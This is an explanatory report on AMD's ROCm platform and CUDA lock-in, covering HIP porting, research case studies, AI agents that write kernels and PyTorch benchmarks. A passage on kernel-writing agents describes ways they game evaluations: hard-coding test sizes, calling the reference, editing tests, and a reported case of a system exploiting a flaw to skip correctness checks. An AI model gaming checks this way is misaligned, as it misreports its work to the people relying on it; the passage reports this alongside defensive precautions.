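# AMD's ROCm software and CUDA lock-in

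## What ties AI software to CUDA, and what ROCm provides instead

ROCm is AMD's mostly open-source software for running computation on its graphics processors (GPUs). It competes with CUDA, the proprietary platform that Nvidia launched in 2006 and for which programmers first wrote most AI software. Each includes a programming language, a compiler, libraries of ready-made routines, and tools for debugging and measuring speed. Nvidia's and AMD's chips execute different machine code, so a program compiled for one does not run as is on the other. CUDA lock-in is the work, time and risk of moving software from Nvidia GPUs to others. It can keep a customer with Nvidia even when AMD offers more memory or a lower price.

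AMD sells its data-centre GPUs under the name Instinct. The most relevant models here are the MI300X (late 2023, MI300 series), the MI355X (2025, MI350 series) and the MI455X (2026). The MI455X is AMD's first GPU for rack-sized systems, and AMD's Helios system links 72 of them, while MI355X systems linked eight (Chips and Cheese, *AMD's Instinct MI455X*, 2026).

### From a line of Python to the chip

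A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU in many threads at once, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. To add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer writes a kernel that adds one pair and launches it with a million threads. Each thread looks up its own index and adds the pair at that position. The hardware runs threads in groups that execute the same instruction together, which AMD calls wavefronts and Nvidia calls warps. A warp has 32 threads, while a wavefront on Instinct GPUs up to the MI350 series has 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may run slowly or return wrong answers on those GPUs.

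Few AI developers write kernels. They describe a model's arithmetic in Python, using a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and rely on existing software to run it. When the model multiplies two matrices, as language models do constantly, and the data is on a GPU, PyTorch calls a library, which is a collection of tuned kernels. The library selects a kernel that suits the shape of the matrices, the number format and the chip. The runtime queues that kernel with the addresses of its data. The driver, which works inside the operating system, gives the program access to the GPU and its memory. If the model spans several GPUs, a communication library then transfers the partial results between them.

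The vendor has usually compiled the library's source code into machine code long before the program runs. But a framework can also generate a new kernel while the program is running, often using Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels, and the compiler then translates it immediately.

| Layer | Task | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX |
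| Matrix library | Multiplies matrices | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt, rocBLAS |
| Neural-network library | Supplies convolutions and similar operations | cuDNN | MIOpen |
| Communication library | Moves data between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL |
| Compiler | Turns kernels into machine code | nvcc | HIP compiler, built on the open-source LLVM |
| Runtime | Queues kernels, manages memory | CUDA runtime | HIP runtime and ROCr |
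| Driver | Connects the operating system to the chip | Nvidia driver | amdgpu |
| Tools | Find faults, measure speed | cuda-gdb, Nsight | ROCgdb, ROCm profilers |

ROCm's libraries do not correspond exactly to Nvidia's. Nvidia's cuDNN also includes kernels for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. In a 2026 brief for buyers of Instinct GPUs, AMD instead points to a separate collection, AITER, for attention and the other core operations of language models. Developers moving from CUDA have to learn such differences one by one.

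### Where the cost of leaving lies

The same brief promises AI computing "without vendor lock-in", based largely on openness. An open-source licence lets anyone read, change and share ROCm's code. How much that helps depends on which part of the cost of switching from CUDA is being considered.

A company that has used CUDA for years is tied to it partly by its existing source code, which includes kernels, build scripts and thousands of calls to Nvidia's functions by name. AMD offers HIP, a C++ dialect modelled closely on CUDA, with tools that translate CUDA code into it. AMD has to keep extending HIP because Nvidia keeps adding functions to CUDA. A decade after the first release, AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.0.0 release notes* still list new HIP functions whose stated purpose is parity with CUDA. ROCm's licence makes little difference here because it covers AMD's code, while the code that has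 to be ported belongs to the customer, or to a supplier who ships only a compiled program and may see no reason to make a second version.

Tuned libraries are harder to imitate than a programming language. A matrix multiplication can be split up in many ways, and the fastest depends on the sizes, the number format and the chip, so AMD's hipBLASLt library includes a catalogue of solutions worked out in advance. According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026), the catalogue for the MI300 series alone took up about 3.8 GB of disk before AMD began compressing it. Software at this level can change how fast a chip runs AI models. In AMD's own tests of May 2025, eight MI300X GPUs ran three language models about 3.5 times as fast with a preview of ROCm 7 as with ROCm 6. Not all of that gain can be attributed to ROCm, because the newer setup also had a much later version of vLLM, a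 serving engine (software that runs a trained model for many users).

An open licence helps here because a customer who finds a slow kernel can read it, fix it and offer the fix to AMD. But the licence doesn't fund the engineers who tune thousands of kernels for each new chip. Nvidia's licences matter too. Nvidia publishes the source of NCCL, its communication library, and AMD builds RCCL by merging that code into its own. *ROCm 10.0*, a post on AMD's developer blog, reports a move from NCCL version 2.28.3 to 2.30.4. Nvidia keeps cuBLAS and the core of cuDNN closed, so AMD has to write and tune its equivalents independently. Even with NCCL's source available, AMD has had to catch up on communication. The post describes this work as a push to close gaps with Nvidia's libraries and as the largest single investment in the release.

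Tools and testing also tie developers to CUDA, though less visibly. Developers need a debugger, a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, and some assurance that new versions of PyTorch will not break working code. Open-source projects get that assurance from automated tests. The licence allows PyTorch to include AMD's code, but somebody must still provide AMD machines for the tests and investigate failures. Operators must also keep ROCm's firmware, driver and other software at matching versions, and while AMD publishes the driver, the server maker distributes the firmware. The PyTorch version matters too, since ROCm 10.2 supports PyTorch 2.15.0 but its validated version of vLLM requires PyTorch 2.14.0. Nvidia's stack also has version rules, but an experienced CUDA team already knows them.

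Programmers' knowledge of CUDA also ties software to it, and a licence affects this tie least. CUDA ran on ordinary gaming cards from its early years, so students could learn it at home, and they kept using it when they took jobs. ROCm for a long time supported mainly professional hardware. AMD can make ROCm quicker to learn with a familiar language, support for cheap GPUs and, since 2026, ROCm.AI, a set of tools that supplies ROCm instructions to AI coding assistants. None of these depends on the source being open, though public code gives both people and assistants more to learn from.

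The speed at which AI changes also ties software to CUDA. A new model may use a form of attention for which no tuned kernel exists. If its developers have prepared only an Nvidia version, users of AMD GPUs must wait for a kernel or write one themselves. Serving engines change just as fast. Between late August and mid-November 2026, the version of vLLM that ROCm supports went from 0.27 to 0.32. AMD advertises "day-0" support, meaning support on the day of release, for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. ROCm's openness makes such support easier because outsiders can add what is missing without asking permission, but it does not give AMD an early copy of a model or make the model's developers test on AMD's chips.

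The claim that ROCm comes "without vendor lock-in" is too strong. Because ROCm is open, customers don't have to depend on AMD alone for repairs and explanations, except in the firmware, which remains closed. But a kernel tuned for the MI355X will need retuning for any other make of GPU, so a team that spends a year on such kernels will find it harder to leave AMD.

### From Close to Metal to ROCm 10

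AMD had made other attempts at a GPU computing platform before ROCm. Close to Metal, a low-level interface from ATI, the graphics company AMD bought in 2006, gave programmers direct access to the GPU. AMD developed it into a kit called Stream. AMD then worked with other chip companies on the Heterogeneous System Architecture, which used intermediate code that was meant to run on many kinds of processor. None of these became a common platform for AI software. In November 2015 AMD announced the Boltzmann Initiative, a plan for new compilers that included a way to port CUDA code, and ROCm grew out of it.

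AMD dates ROCm 1.0 to April 2016 and says it was aimed at high-performance computing, which is used for scientific simulation. Some accounts give November 2016 as the launch date, but that was the release of version 1.3. The name stood for Radeon Open Compute until AMD dropped the long form because "Open Compute" was another organisation's registered trademark. Large laboratories became ROCm's showcase users, and the American supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan both run on it. These laboratories employ specialists who can adapt their own code, but most companies that buy GPUs for AI cannot count on having such staff.

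ROCm 6 arrived in December 2023 together with the MI300X, AMD's main bid for the market in large language models. For users, the release mainly added support for that chip, and work on this support continued for months. AMD's *Releases* puts the stability and speed of MI300 applications first in its notes for version 6.1. Support for consumer cards came later and piecemeal. Warp2Search's *ROCm 6.4.1 released* reports that this 2025 version added Radeon cards of the then newest generation, RDNA 4, on two Linux distributions. Windows developers had only a separate, smaller package, the HIP SDK, available since 2023.

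ROCm 7, released on 16 September 2025, added support for AMD's MI350X and MI355X GPUs and the number formats they were built for. AMD's *ROCm 7.0.0 release notes* (2025) list FP4, FP6 and FP8, which store a number in four, six and eight bits respectively. So few bits cover only a narrow range of values, so the "MX" versions of these formats let a small block of numbers share one scaling factor. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, but they are less precise.

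One change in the notes, to the FP8 number format, directly affects lock-in. The MI300 series used its own variant of FP8, in which the same eight bits generally represent half the value they have in the industry's common format, so software had to convert models published in the common format. AMD's libraries adopted the common format on the MI350 series. ROCm 7, a Linux release, also brought HIP's behaviour closer to that of other programming models, but the changes broke compatibility with earlier releases, and some applications needed recompiling. AMD also began to ship the driver separately from the rest of ROCm, so that operators could update one without the other.

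ROCm's version numbers became confusing when AMD ran two series at once. Production releases went from 7.0 to 7.2, while AMD numbered previews of a rebuilt ROCm from 7.9 upwards. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.13.0 release notes* warned readers that the two series were separate. The previews tried out TheRock, an automated system that builds and tests all the parts of ROCm together. TheRock reached production with version 7.14.

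ROCm 10 followed on 27 August 2026. AMD skipped 8 and 9 and tied the number to the platform's tenth anniversary. The main change for users is in how AMD distributes ROCm. A single release now covers Instinct GPUs, Radeon cards and Ryzen processors with built-in graphics, on both Linux and Windows, and the separate HIP SDK for Windows is gone. AMD (2026) tells Instinct customers that they can install only the parts a job needs or start from tested containers, which package a serving engine with everything it requires. AMD plans to release a new version about every six weeks. HIP, the part that programmers write against, keeps its own numbering and was at 7.17 in ROCm 10.2, so the break is smaller than the jump to 10 suggests.

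AMD has kept to the schedule so far. It released version 10.1 on 5 October and version 10.2, the newest as of early December, on 18 November. According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026), version 10.1 added hipThreads, which moves code written for many processor threads to a GPU without a full rewrite, and a C++ standard library for use inside kernels.

### What ROCm runs on now

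ROCm now supports a wide range of hardware. AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) lists the Instinct MI100 through the MI350 series, three generations of Radeon cards, and laptop processors in the Ryzen 100 series. A student can therefore learn HIP on an ordinary AMD laptop, just as students have long learned CUDA on laptops with Nvidia GPUs.

ROCm 10 offers less on Windows than on Linux, although AMD calls it "one stack". Windows users get HIP, the mathematical libraries and PyTorch, and only on Radeon and Ryzen hardware. JAX, vLLM, SGLang (another serving engine), TensorFlow, RCCL and most of the profilers require Linux. AMD released ROCm 10.0 for Windows as an archive to unpack by hand, and has promised installers for later in 2026. Windows users can write a kernel or try out a model on a desktop, but they need Linux to rehearse a data-centre deployment.

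A more consequential gap is that neither the matrix nor the 10.2 release notes list AMD's most important GPU, the MI455X, as supported. In July, AMD (2026) launched Helios, which combines MI455X GPUs with processors, networking and ROCm. The notes do show preparations for newer hardware. AMD's monitoring tool now recognises HBM4, the type of memory in the MI455X, and several components have code for gfx1250, a chip that is absent from the table of supported devices. AMD may well supply its first Helios customers directly, but four months after the launch, the public documentation still did not list which driver, firmware and framework versions AMD had validated together for the MI455X.

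## Moving CUDA code to AMD GPUs: HIP, HIPIFY and AI agents

A company with its own CUDA code can move it to AMD GPUs by rewriting it in HIP, AMD's C++ dialect. Most HIP functions take the same arguments as their CUDA counterparts and have nearly the same names. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`. AMD's HIPIFY tools can therefore do much of the rewriting automatically. Code that depends on how Nvidia's chips work is harder to move, because the function names often don't show that dependence.

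### How HIP and HIPIFY work

A HIP source file contains ordinary C++ for the main processor and kernels for the GPU. To build for AMD, the HIP compiler separates the two, turns the kernels into machine code for each GPU model the developer has listed, and packs everything into one executable. To build for Nvidia, HIP uses Nvidia's compiler. In that case, HIP is little more than a set of header files in which `hipMalloc` calls `cudaMalloc`. Some libraries work similarly, such as hipBLAS, which passes a matrix multiplication to rocBLAS on AMD GPUs and to cuBLAS on Nvidia GPUs. A team can therefore maintain one HIP source for both AMD and Nvidia GPUs and lose little speed on Nvidia. But it still needs CUDA on its Nvidia machines, and it has to wait for HIP to support new CUDA functions.

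HIPIFY consists of two tools. The simpler one, hipify-perl, searches the source text for CUDA names and replaces them with HIP names. It needs only the source files, but it doesn't analyse the program, so it misses names that a macro assembles from fragments. The other tool, hipify-clang, parses the program into a syntax tree and translates the CUDA calls it finds there. Venkat, Świrydowicz and colleagues point out in *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability* (2025) that it also checks that the original code is correct. However, hipify-clang requires a CUDA installation, even on a machine that has only AMD GPUs, and source code that compiles.

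Neither tool can translate code that has no AMD counterpart. Some CUDA kernels contain lines of PTX, Nvidia's assembly language, which programmers use to reach instructions that CUDA's C++ doesn't offer. A developer has to rewrite those lines by hand. Nvidia's libraries also include functions that AMD's lack. For these, the developer can write a replacement and direct HIPIFY to it, or let the tool stop with an error.

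These gaps usually come to light when the developer tries to build the program. A wrong assumption about the hardware may not. The following CUDA kernel adds up as many numbers as there are threads in one hardware group:

```
__global__ void sum(const float *x, float *total) {
    float v = x[threadIdx.x];
    for (int offset = 16; offset > 0; offset /= 2)
        v += __shfl_down(v, offset);
    if (threadIdx.x == 0) *total = v;
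}
```

The main program looks up the group size, copies that many numbers to the GPU and launches one thread for each:

```
cudaDeviceGetAttribute(&n, cudaDevAttrWarpSize, 0);
cudaMalloc(&x, n * sizeof(float));
cudaMemcpy(x, input, n * sizeof(float), cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);
sum<<<1, n>>>(x, total);
```

HIPIFY changes `cuda` to `hip` in the first three of these lines, with a slightly longer name for the group-size attribute. The launch line and the kernel can stay as they are, because HIP uses the same words for everything in them. (Current CUDA code uses a longer form of the shuffle function, `__shfl_down_sync`, which also specifies the participating threads.)

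On an Nvidia GPU, `n` is 32. The shuffle function lets each thread read a value held by another thread in its group, here the thread `offset` places further along. In the first round, thread 0 adds the value from thread 16, thread 1 adds the value from thread 17, and so on. After four more rounds, with offsets of 8, 4, 2 and 1, thread 0 holds the sum of all 32 values and writes it to memory. If every value is 1, the result is 32.

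On an MI355X, `n` is 64. The loop still starts at 16, so values from threads 32 to 63 never reach thread 0, and the program returns 32 as the sum of 64 ones, with no error message. Starting the loop at `warpSize / 2` corrects the result on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Always launching 32 threads would also give the right answer, but would leave half of the wavefront idle.

AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, has wavefronts of 32 threads, so the original loop would work on it, but a kernel rewritten for exactly 64 threads would need changing again.

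*AMDKernelVault*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Huang and colleagues at AMD, warns that translated code can also retain block sizes and memory layouts chosen for Nvidia's chips. Such code may not compile or may run slowly.

### What research groups found when they ported their code

How much these leftovers slow the code depends on the program. Particle physicists use a Python library called Awkward Array for lists of uneven length, such as the tracks from each collision. Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Vendor Gap* that direct HIP ports of its irregular kernels ran 5 to 10 times slower than they should. One of these kernels, called carry, copies values from scattered places in memory into a new list. Neighbouring threads read distant addresses, so the caches help little. Branches add to the slowdown. When threads in a group take different branches, the hardware runs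 the branches one after another while the other threads wait, and more threads wait in a group of 64 than in a smaller group.

Osborne and colleagues made three changes to this kernel. They moved conditions out of the inner loop so that all 64 threads would execute the same instructions, read four 32-bit numbers in one 128-bit load, and reduced the number of values each thread holds at once, which lets more wavefronts share the chip. For other kernels, they also had to give up the CUDA habit of fusing two steps into one kernel. Fusing is typically faster on Nvidia GPUs because the intermediate results don't have to go out to memory and back, but on AMD GPUs the fused kernels needed so many registers that two separate kernels were often faster.

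Osborne and colleagues write that the reworked carry kernel matches its CUDA equivalent, but their published measurements don't include that comparison. The measurements compare two older MI210 GPUs with 128 processor cores, and the speedups range from 1.03 times for a sum to 12.5 times for a count. The figure of 5 to 10 is best taken as the group's estimate for one difficult class of kernels, and is a poor guide to regular work such as multiplying large matrices.

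Venkat and colleagues, three of whom work at AMD, had little trouble with translation but found that one library was slow. Their program, FFTMatvec, has been used in research on tsunami warnings. It multiplies vectors by block-triangular Toeplitz matrices, in which the same blocks repeat along the diagonals. The group maintained only the CUDA source and used hipify-perl to translate it each time they built the program for AMD. PyTorch also generates its AMD code from CUDA source. Almost all of FFTMatvec converted. The exception was a function in Nvidia's cuTENSOR library that rearranges arrays of double-precision complex numbers. AMD's hipTensor did not yet have this function, so the group wrote a kernel to replace it.

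The translated program ran, but multiplying by the transposed matrix was slow, and the group traced the problem to AMD's rocBLAS library. The benchmarks used 1,001 matrices at a time, each with 100 rows and 5,000 columns. The transposed multiplication produces 5,000 results per matrix, and rocBLAS launched a separate block of threads for each result. Each of these roughly five million blocks had only 100 products to add up, so the GPU spent much of its time starting blocks. The group wrote a kernel in which each block computes several results and reads memory in larger pieces.

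Because rocBLAS is open source, they could add this kernel to the library without changing their own program. They have since merged it into the development version of rocBLAS, so other users will benefit too. With Nvidia's closed cuBLAS, they would have had to write a workaround in their own code or wait for Nvidia.

With the new kernel, the matrix step reached about 70% of peak memory bandwidth on the MI250X and MI300X. On the newer MI355X it reached only about 35%, most likely because AMD had not yet released versions of these kernels tuned for that chip. A working port can therefore lose half its efficiency on a newer chip until someone tunes the library again. FFTMatvec ran on up to 4,096 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer. All the timings are for AMD GPUs, so they don't show how the port compares with the original on Nvidia hardware.

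Octopus, a program that simulates electrons in molecules and solids, compiles its GPU kernels while it is running, and HIPIFY doesn't fully convert the functions this requires. The developers needed an AMD version after a Max Planck computing centre installed AMD MI300A chips in 2024. Tancogne-Dejean, Lüders and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* that the developers wrote macros that substitute HIP names for CUDA names at compile time. This took few changes, because most of the functions have the same form in both. The drawback of this method in general, according to Venkat and colleagues, is that somebody has to add macros whenever a program begins to use another CUDA function.

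Tancogne-Dejean and colleagues give no timings for the AMD version. The project's test machines they describe include Nvidia GPUs but no AMD GPUs, and the project's ready-made GPU container is for CUDA. A change that breaks the AMD version could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that breaks the Nvidia version.

### Routes that avoid HIPIFY

ZLUDA is meant to run compiled CUDA programs on other makes of GPU. It replaces Nvidia's driver library and translates a program's PTX code when the program loads. This could help customers whose supplier doesn't ship source code, which both HIPIFY tools need. But Atif, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) still class ZLUDA as a prototype in *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection*. SCALE is a compiler that turns CUDA source directly into programs for AMD GPUs. Venkat and colleagues judged in 2025 that SCALE was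 not yet ready for production software.

Kokkos and SYCL take more work at the start because the developer has to rewrite the program in a C++ layer that no GPU maker owns. The program can then be built for Nvidia, AMD or Intel GPUs. Atif and colleagues tested these and other layers on programs from particle physics experiments. Launching a kernel takes from a few to many tens of microseconds, and Kokkos could add tens more, especially on AMD GPUs. HIP and SYCL added no large delay. The extra time hardly matters for a kernel that runs for a second, but it can severely slow a program made of thousands of very short kernels. The group also found no version of SYCL that could run kernels from several CPU threads at the same time on AMD GPUs.

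Atif and colleagues conclude that no layer is best for every program. For a team with a lot of CUDA code, HIP has the advantage that the translated code still looks familiar. Kokkos or SYCL makes more sense for a new project, which has nothing to rewrite.

The 2024 wording of Nvidia's CUDA licence forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's development kit in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. This clause covers compiled output, so it doesn't stop developers from translating source code they wrote themselves. HIPIFY and SCALE both work from source code. The legal risk is greater with ZLUDA, which works from code produced by Nvidia's compiler.

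### AI agents that port and tune kernels

After HIPIFY has done the renaming, people still have to find wrong assumptions, replace missing functions and tune the result. AMD now wants much of this done by AI agents, which are language models that edit code, run it and use the outcome to choose their next edit. AMD Skills, ROCm.AI's instructions for coding assistants, cover migrating and debugging code and work with Claude, Cursor and Codex. Another part of ROCm.AI, Hyperloom, works on a whole serving workload. It measures where time is spent, rewrites the slow kernels and tests the new versions. By AMD's own account, this helps do in hours what used to take specialists weeks.

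AMD also develops GEAK, an agent for individual kernels and the code around them. AMD's *GEAK V3* introduces the current version, which can change kernels spread over several files and searches a project for existing tests. It handles kernels written in HIP, Triton and FlyDSL.

Liu and colleagues describe how such a loop works. It starts with an operation written in PyTorch, whose output is treated as correct. A model writes a HIP kernel for the same operation, and the ROCm compiler builds it. The system then runs both versions on a range of inputs and accepts differences of up to about one part in ten thousand. It times kernels that pass. If a kernel fails, a model uses the errors to suggest a correction, and the loop repeats until a kernel passes or the attempts run out.

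Liu and colleagues used this loop to collect 62,153 working HIP kernels, many of them written by GPT-5 in late 2025. They then trained a model on these kernels, keeping it to 8 billion parameters so that companies could run it on their own AMD machines. On a test of converting PyTorch operations to HIP, it scored 34% with one answer per task, the highest of the models compared. About two-thirds of its answers were still wrong, and only the tests could identify them.

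If an agent is judged on whether its kernels pass the tests and run fast, it can score well without writing a good kernel. It can write code that works only for the sizes in the test, call the PyTorch version and return its answer, or change the test. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced large speedups from a system that wrote CUDA kernels, then had to correct its claims because the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

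Liu and colleagues, whose collection draws on tasks from Sakana's archive, discard Triton kernels that pass only for particular inputs or shapes. Other precautions are to keep the tests and expected answers where the agent cannot edit them, and to clear the GPU's memory between runs so that a new kernel can't return a correct answer left over from an earlier one. Poorly chosen inputs can also hide honest mistakes. The faulty sum kernel above would pass on an MI355X if the test always used 32 numbers.

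### Anthropic's three-day port

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said that getting its software to run on a new kind of chip usually took 6 to 12 months, but took about three days on the MI355X with its model Claude Mythos Preview. It made the claim in November 2026 in material for investors in its planned share offering, according to Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). Anthropic said Claude ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernels, with little human help, and reached a usable speed.

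According to a footnote in the material, the result applied only to prompt processing for a single Anthropic model. Downing (2026) describes the same limit in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had already reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's serving software running on AMD hardware. This may have been the same work.

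Prompt processing is the stage in which a model reads the user's text before writing an answer. It consists largely of big matrix multiplications because the model can read many words at once. The model then writes the answer one word at a time, which depends more on memory speed and often needs different kernels. The three days therefore covered one part of serving one model, and no training. The 6 to 12 months seem to refer to the larger job of adopting a new chip platform, which Sina says normally occupies dozens of engineers for months, so dividing one figure by the other would exaggerate the gain. "Usable" also doesn't specify how the speed compared with Nvidia's GPUs, and Anthropic was presenting its own product to potential investors.

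The result is still important because writing kernels for an unfamiliar chip used to require rare specialists, and here a model did nearly all of it. But Anthropic had advantages that most companies lack. It designed the model it was porting, so it had working code to check every step against and people who could recognise a bad result. It could also use Claude as much as it wanted. AMD said in July, when it announced Anthropic's larger order, that Anthropic was already using the MI355X, so the chip was not entirely new to the company.

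An ordinary team with its own CUDA kernels shares one of these advantages. Its existing program gives the right answer for any input, so the agent's kernels can be tested against it. ROCm's openness may also help. SemiAnalysis argues that AMD is better placed than Nvidia for work by agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. The rocBLAS repair supports this, since the cause of the slowness was visible in the library's code. A team with few tests, or with programs whose results are hard to check, will gain much less, because it can't tell whether the agent's kernels are right.

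Agents may make old CUDA code much easier to move to AMD GPUs, but AMD could still fail to catch up, because agents also tune kernels for Nvidia GPUs and the best of those may keep getting faster. Liu and colleagues cite one such system, AVO, which improves kernels over long unattended runs.

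## Running PyTorch and serving models on ROCm: how it works and how it tested

For companies that use GPUs only through PyTorch or a serving engine, how hard it is to leave Nvidia depends on whether that software runs correctly and fast on AMD GPUs. It now often does on a single machine, but results across many machines are still uneven.

### From a PyTorch script to an AMD kernel

These lines multiply two matrices on an AMD GPU:

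```
a = torch.randn(8192, 8192, device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
b = torch.randn(8192, 8192, device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
c = torch.matmul(a, b)
```

PyTorch's ROCm version keeps "cuda" as its name for the GPU, so scripts written for Nvidia can run unchanged. To tell the two versions apart, a script can check `torch.version.hip`, which is empty in the Nvidia version. PyTorch's developers convert its CUDA source to HIP when they build the ROCm version, so nothing translates the script as it runs.

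At the third line, PyTorch passes the job to hipBLASLt or the older rocBLAS. That library selects a kernel for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Python keeps running the lines that follow until one needs the result.

In the summer of 2024, PyTorch ran slowly on the MI300X for many users because one function used the wrong library. Most models call F.linear to multiply a layer's input by its weights. It should be as fast as torch.matmul, since both only pass work to a library. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, found that F.linear was much slower. torch.matmul used hipBLASLt, which AMD had tuned for the MI300X, but AMD had left F.linear on rocBLAS. F.linear still gave correct results without an error, so a user could easily have blamed the chip. AMD fixed the fault after they reported it.

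Even the right library could select a poor kernel. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's libraries selected the wrong kernel for most matrix shapes, while Nvidia's usually selected a good one. AMD's remedy was a PyTorch setting that times the candidate kernels on the user's machine. This took one or two hours for a modern language model and had to be repeated after small changes to the code.

### Triton, JAX and the serving engines

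Triton avoids some of these differences because its programmers write operations on whole blocks of numbers, such as "load this block, multiply it by that one, store the result", instead of assigning work to individual threads. Triton's compiler turns this into intermediate code, and a separate back end for each vendor then assigns the numbers to threads and produces the machine code. When a programmer sums a block, the compiler generates the exchanges between 32 or 64 threads, so the faulty sum in the HIP example could not arise in this way.

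Speed still depends on the block size. Triton can time several sizes and keep the fastest, but someone has to include sizes that suit AMD GPUs among those it tries.

LMCache, a program that stores intermediate results for serving engines, had a feature that relied on a CUDA-only kernel library. Developers rewrote the three kernels the feature needed in Triton, and LMCache now switches to them when it detects ROCm.

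JAX instead uses a compiler, XLA, which turns a whole model into GPU code and calls AMD's libraries for large matrix multiplications. The independent tests described below used PyTorch or a serving engine, so they provide little evidence of how JAX performs.

For years, AMD's best versions of vLLM and SGLang were modified copies that lagged behind the originals. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that stable ROCm support reached upstream vLLM in January 2026. In June, vLLM's developers added AMD versions of eight major groups of tests, but AMD missed its goal of matching 90% of the gating tests for CUDA by late July.

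AMD also has its own engine, ATOM, which is often the fastest on AMD's chips. But ATOM lacks features that companies need in production, and most AI labs don't want to use it there. Results with ATOM therefore show what the hardware can do, while results with upstream vLLM or SGLang are closer to what a typical customer will get.

### The MI300X tests of 2024

Patel and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, which has produced much of the independent evidence on ROCm. The firm also advises AMD, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how it has helped AMD modernise its software development over several years. SemiAnalysis therefore has some interest in showing that AMD improves when it takes the advice. The firm also has ties to Nvidia, which has supplied GPUs for its tests. The results are easier to trust because SemiAnalysis publishes its benchmark code and engineers from both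 companies check the settings.

The 2024 study compared the MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200 over five months. Its simplest test timed matrix multiplications, mostly in sizes Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The group cleared the cache between runs and took the median time, because a warm cache or a single best run can make a chip look faster than it is in practice.

In BF16, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), or 47% of the 1,307 that AMD advertised. The Nvidia chips reached about 720, or 73% of their advertised 989. In FP8, the MI300X reached about 990 TFLOP/s, compared with 1,280 for the Nvidia chips. AMD's chip was thus 14% slower in BF16 and 22% slower in FP8, despite its higher advertised speed. Its figures came from a custom build by an AMD engineer that took about five hours to compile, and the public release was slower.

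The next tests trained four language models on a single machine. The MI300X was slower than both Nvidia chips on every model in BF16, with both AMD's public release and the custom build of 25 November. The gap was widest on Mistral 7B, where the Nvidia chips were more than 2.5 times as fast. Mistral 7B makes a small change to the usual design, letting each word attend only to a window of recent words, and AMD's software was not well tuned for it. PyTorch had added a feature for such patterns, FlexAttention, in August 2024, but it did not yet work properly on AMD GPUs.

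Shortly before publication, AMD sent Patel and colleagues a development build dated 21 December. With it, the MI300X beat both the H100 and the H200 in BF16 on Llama 3 8B and on a four-layer stand-in for Llama 3 70B. It still lost on a small GPT model and came slightly behind the H100 on Mistral. Patel and colleagues published these results but gave them less weight because AMD had not merged the code even into its own main branch, almost no customer would build PyTorch from such code, and Nvidia's results came from stable public releases.

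That is a fair way to judge a purchase in December 2024, but the late build is some of the study's most useful evidence on lock-in. New software alone moved the same chip from behind the H200 to ahead of it on two models, so much of what held AMD back was evidently software that AMD could fix.

Part of the MI300X's disadvantage in training came from hardware, so better software could not fix it. Across two machines, the H100 trained 10% to 25% faster. Training GPUs must repeatedly add up their results and share the total, and with 32 GPUs the MI300X did this at half the H100's speed for typical message sizes. This was partly because AMD's communication library was weaker and partly because of how the GPUs were wired together. Inside a machine, one MI300X could send another 64 gigabytes of data per second, while an H100 could send 450 because Nvidia connects its GPUs through switches. AMD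 first used such switches in Helios.

### Training since then

AMD had never submitted a result to MLPerf Training when Patel and colleagues wrote. In this industry benchmark, companies report how long they take to train a model to a set quality, so they gain nothing from settings that speed up data processing but slow the model's learning. By version 6.0, in June 2026, ten partners were submitting results on Instinct GPUs. AMD highlights a run that trained the image generator FLUX.1 on 512 GPUs in Oracle's cloud, and says it matched the scale of Nvidia's largest submission. That can only refer to the same round or the same model, because Nvidia had already submitted results from more than 11,000 H100s by 2024. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Nvidia used up to 10,240 GPUs in the November round.

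ROCm can therefore train a model on hundreds of GPUs, but it is much less certain how well it would work on the tens of thousands that the largest language models need. SemiAnalysis found that training on AMD took months of help from AMD's engineers. Its later tests have concentrated on inference, so there is no comparable update on training.

### Inference on a single machine

Inference suited AMD better from the start, because the MI300X had a lot of memory and could read it quickly. A machine with eight MI300X GPUs had 1,536 GB, while one with eight H100s had 640 GB, too little to hold DeepSeek V3 in FP8.

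In May 2025, Chen, Patel and colleagues published tests on single machines in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*. They raised the number of simultaneous users step by step and recorded the total output and the wait for each user. The MI325X, an MI300X with more memory, beat the H200 on the largest Llama 3 model when both ran vLLM and the answers were long. But with Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, the H200 produced up to 1.5 times the output of the MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200 was well ahead of both on the models it could run at the time.

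Chen and colleagues also found that models scored lower on accuracy tests with ROCm than with CUDA, which they attributed to too little automated testing and less precise kernels. They also found that few cloud companies rented out AMD GPUs, which kept short-term rental prices high enough to make Nvidia the better value in every case.

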